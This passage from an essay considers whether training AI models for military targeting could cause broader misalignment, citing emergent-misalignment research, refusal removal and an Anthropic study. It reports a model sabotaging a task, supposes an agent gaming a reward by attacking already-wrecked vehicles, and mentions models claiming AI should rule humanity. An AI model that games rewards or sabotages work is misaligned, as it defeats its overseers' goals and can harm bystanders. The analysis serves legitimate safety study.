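It isn't obvious that training on targeting would have the same effect. Examples of an assistant helping an authorised officer plan lawful attacks and pointing out the risks to civilians might be more like the computer security class than the hidden security holes. Training that rewards the assistant for concealing weak evidence or ignoring bystanders would be more worrying, as would reinforcement learning with a reward that an agent can cheat. If developers trained an agent on a scheme like Ukraine's points for confirmed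 hits, and it learned to earn points by attacking vehicles that were already wrecked, the Anthropic study would give them a reason to check how it behaved elsewhere.

Removing refusals, as EdgeRunner AI did, seems to be a different kind of change. Betley and colleagues compared their model with one trained to accept harmful requests, which accepted more of them but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A military model that refuses less may therefore be easier to misuse without having become hostile in general. Developers could check by asking the model the same unrelated questions before and after training.

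Most of these experiments don't show that narrow training creates a final goal, because a model can output the claim that AI should rule humanity without working towards that outcome. The sabotage in the Anthropic study comes closer, because the model acted on a task instead of answering a question. Even if training on lethal work did give some future agent a lasting goal of harming people, that would be a goal its developers never meant to give it, and it wouldn't show that the agent's function had been its goal all along.
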